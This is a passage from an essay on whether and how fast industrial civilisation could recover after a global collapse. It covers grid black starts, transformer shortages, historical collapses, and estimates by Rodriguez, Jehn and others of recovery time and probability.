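Wiping the computers and reinstalling everything from backups can fail because the backups may be infected too. If an intruder broke in during March and struck in September, every copy made in between is suspect. The February copy is clean, but it lacks six months of changes to the grid's settings. A new copy from the supplier may need an internet connection and an online licence check, so recovery would again depend on telecommunications.

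Checking the code can also be difficult. In a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that someone could alter a compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into a working program, so that it secretly added a back door to what it produced. The altered compiler could also insert the same alteration into new versions of itself, so reading their source code would not reveal it. Few attackers would attempt this, and comparing the output of independently made compilers can expose it.

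False readings would be most dangerous when operators join islands, the sections of the grid that have been restarted separately, because a wrong measurement could lead them to connect two that are out of step and damage a generator. Crews could check the readings at each substation with portable instruments, but this would be slow. The Ukrainian companies spent months repairing their control centres. No national grid is publicly known to have done a black start while its operators distrusted their control software, so nobody has measured how long the delay would be.

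### Waiting for transformers

A black start also requires the main equipment to still work. Large transformers are the hardest part to replace, and the best evidence of how long replacing them would take is how long buyers wait for them in normal times.

In the second quarter of 2025 the average wait was 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, according to survey figures in Power Magazine. Analysts quoted by pv magazine (2026) put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

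Waits for grid equipment have grown a great deal, though sources disagree about how much. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) reports a fourfold increase since before 2022. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024, which is about 2.4 times as long.

Much of the wait for a large transformer is time spent in a queue, so in an emergency a government could shorten it by moving a blacked-out city to the front. Manufacturers would still have to design and test each transformer individually, and the United States has only one domestic producer of the special steel for the cores, as National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* notes. A large transformer often weighs 100 to 400 tons, and The Invading Sea reports that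 some have to travel on one of about ten suitable railcars in the country.

Recovery time therefore depends heavily on how many transformers are ruined. EPRI estimates that a nuclear pulse would put 3 to 14 at risk of overheating, a number that spares and priority orders might cover. If 200 needed those railcars instead, and each delivery occupied one for a month, ten railcars would take 20 months to deliver them all, even if every transformer were ready to ship.

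Yao and Dvorkin expect supply to fall further behind. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports their finding that the US could be short of nearly 15% of the transformers it needs by 2030 if demand grows quickly. Data centres, including those that run AI systems, account for up to two-thirds of the expected shortages of grid equipment. Reliance on automation could therefore slow a recovery even if no machine failed, because data centres compete for the equipment that a damaged grid would need. The forecast is uncertain because manufacturers keep much of their data private, so the study uses supplies of materials such as copper as a stand-in.

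Stockpiling spares is the direct remedy for parts shortages. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* suggests considering strategic reserves of parts that are important and hard to obtain. It lists large transformers among the vulnerable transmission parts, but finds that parts for power stations, such as gas turbines, are generally more vulnerable.

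All these waiting times assume that the factories have power. After a worldwide breakdown, the transformer factory might itself be waiting for a transformer.

### What past collapses can teach

The video channel A Happier World describes several historical recoveries in its summary of the chapter on collapse in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, but the population recovered within two centuries. In Hiroshima, water pumps and a limited rail service were running again days after the atomic bomb. Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its peak population.

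The recoveries of Hiroshima and of Europe after the Black Death don't show how people would recover if every industrial region failed at once. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and the Black Death left Europe's fields, tools and governments largely in place.

Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, has studied older collapses extensively. According to a summary of his talk, NDIAS's *Goliath's Curse* (2023), collapses have usually been good for most people, "yet that is set to change". When a state fell, its subjects often escaped taxes and forced labour. In his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp expects a modern global collapse to be long-lasting and worse than any before it. He told the *Guardian* that year that people in the past could easily go back to farming or to hunting and gathering, while most people today have specialised jobs and depend on global infrastructure.

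Kemp's contrast is a reason not to take comfort from how people survived the fall of Rome. Roman farmers still had their oxen and seed after the empire fell. Office workers in a modern city have neither, and even if they did, the surrounding land could not feed everyone without fuel and fertiliser. People could therefore return to farming only during or after a famine.

It doesn't follow that everyone would die or that the loss would be permanent. Roughly a quarter of the world's workers are still in agriculture, many on small farms with few machines, and Moersdorf and colleagues expect much smaller yield losses in Africa than in Europe or North America. These farmers would suffer from the loss of trade and medicine, but they would keep the farming knowledge that office workers lack. Kemp focuses on how many people a collapse would kill and says less about what the survivors' grandchildren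 could build.

### The case for a second industrial revolution

Rodriguez takes up that question in a separate draft, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years later. She warns that parts of it are probably wrong, and says she now considers permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote it, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder.

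Her case rests on the machines and materials that survivors would inherit. They could learn how a machine works by taking one apart, whereas the first industrial societies had to invent theirs. They could melt down scrap instead of smelting ore. They might also find a long precision screw in an abandoned workshop. Machinists need one to cut other accurate screws, and it took two or three centuries to perfect. In the 1980s, one machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators.

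Books would survive too. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counts about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Simple knowledge in those books, such as the need to keep sewage away from drinking water, would save many lives even without industry.

MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion for a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity. That would leave 80 million people, about as many as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have far better tools and knowledge. A Happier World's summary concludes that they would probably industrialise again, perhaps after centuries.

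The two arguments are not independent. MacAskill advised Rodriguez on her project, and she was supervised by Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* supplies most of her technical detail.

### Coal, skill and repeated collapse

Dartnell is more doubtful about energy. His *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015) considers a society that has to start again after its predecessors have burned the easily reached coal and oil. Early steam engines wasted most of their fuel, and people could keep improving them only because coal was cheap. A passage reproduced in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* adds that modern industry needs very high temperatures, which are hard to reach without burning something, but the fuel could be charcoal, which Brazil already uses to make iron.

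Rodriguez replies that plenty of coal remains near the surface. One open mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850. But that mine relies on enormous excavators and long trains, so its output doesn't show how much people with shovels could dig. MacAskill worries that the accessible coal is disappearing, and counts this as another reason to stop burning coal now.

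If a hectare of managed woodland yields as much energy each year as two tons of coal, replacing the 50 million tons of coal Britain used in 1850 would take about 25 million hectares, slightly more than the whole of Great Britain. Turning the wood into charcoal would waste much of its energy and require more land still. A world of 80 million people would have plenty of forest, but cutting and moving the wood would take a great many workers. Lack of coal would therefore make a second industrial revolution slower and smaller, and might confine it to places with forests and rivers, but would not necessarily prevent it.

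Depleted ores are a lesser problem than depleted coal. Burning coal destroys it, but much of the copper already mined remains above ground in cables and pipes.

Skills may be harder to recover than metal. Much practical knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and can't fully write it down. Rodriguez mentions islanders in Vanuatu who lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Europeans mostly lost the art of making concrete until 1824, even though Roman buildings were still standing. Small communities are especially at risk, because if only three people know a craft, they could all die in one bad winter. Rodriguez answers that the Romans' successors lacked modern libraries, and that the most useful knowledge is simple enough to learn from books. That is convincing for hygiene and crop rotation, but less so for making a reliable turbine.

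Automation could make recovery harder if workers lose manual skills before any collapse begins. A machinist who has only loaded programs into a computer-controlled lathe cannot teach an apprentice to run a manual one. No one knows how common such losses are across trades.

A rebuilt civilisation could also collapse again. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* argues that repeated setbacks might keep humanity from ever advancing much further, and Rodriguez agrees that there may be enough resources for a few recoveries but not for many. Suppose each recovery has a 90% chance of success, and each recovered civilisation has a 50% chance of collapsing before it becomes secure. The chance that humanity eventually fails to recover is then about 18%, compared with 10% for a single recovery. If the chance of success also falls by ten percentage points with each attempt, the chance of eventual failure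 rises to about 28%.

### How long, and how likely

Jehn (2024) estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He adds up three stages: about 2,000 years to establish farming, based on archaeology in the Near East; 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society, based on 23 historical series; and 500 to industrialise, based on the falling share of Europeans who worked on farms. China made much of that last change in about 50 years, but it could borrow technology from countries that already had it.

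Jehn's figure describes how long each stage takes if it happens, and he considers the last one quite uncertain. He also starts the count from a very low point. Survivors who still farmed could skip the first 2,000 years, and those with books might shorten the rest.

Rodriguez tries to account for such advantages. She guesses that if history ran again from the first farmers, industry would take 10,000 years on average to appear. She then estimates how much faster or slower survivors would go:

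| Influence | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, minus depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain's industrial revolution was a lucky accident and the average wait is really 90,000 years, recovery would take 1,000 to 33,000 years. The institutions account for most of the speed-up, and Rodriguez calls her view of them very speculative. Without them, her main estimate would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

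To get a probability, she asks whether humanity would avoid natural extinction for that long. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests a yearly risk below 1 in 870,000. Over 3,700 years, that leaves

(1 − 1/870,000)³⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.996,

or a 99.6% chance of surviving. Her overall range for recovery is 97% to 99.99%. If she uses a less favourable limit of 1 in 14,000, based on *Homo sapiens* alone, her pessimistic range falls to between 32% and 93%.

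This calculation assumes that people who survive long enough will industrialise, so recovery fails only if a natural disaster kills everyone first. In the model, coal depletion can slow them down but never stop them, and there is no second collapse. The 97% is therefore closer to an estimate of survival than of recovery, and it should not settle the dispute.

Other published figures measure different things. The programme notes for *Existential Risks*, an interview with Kemp on the podcast The Great Simplification, list several of these figures but loosely describe some as figures for collapse or extinction. The table uses the original definitions.

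| Author | What the figure covers | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Diamond | Collapse of the world as we know it by 2050 | 49% | Judgement |
| Martin Rees | Present civilisation failing to survive this century | About 50% | Judgement |
| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 6 | Judgement, after reviewing each risk |
| Nick Bostrom | Existential disaster, with no fixed date | At least 25% | Judgement |
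| Anders Sandberg and Bostrom | Human extinction by 2100 | 19% | Median of an informal poll at a 2008 conference |
| Rodriguez | Recovery of technological civilisation after a collapse | 97% to 99.99% | Calculation from guessed inputs |

Only Rodriguez's figure is about recovery. Ord's covers extinction and inescapable tyranny as well as permanent collapse. None of the figures is an estimate of the chance that a self-inflicted breakdown would lead to a permanent collapse. A comment on *W-risk and the technological wavefront* claims that most scholars of existential risk put the chance of recovery above 90% if something like the scientific method survives, but this figure too is based on opinion.

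In his chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield considers a collapse without recovery unlikely but impossible to rule out, though his account is short and gives no numerical estimate. He thinks the ethical and political systems that would dominate a recovered world matter more, because people could regain their power stations and factories under governments much worse than today's.
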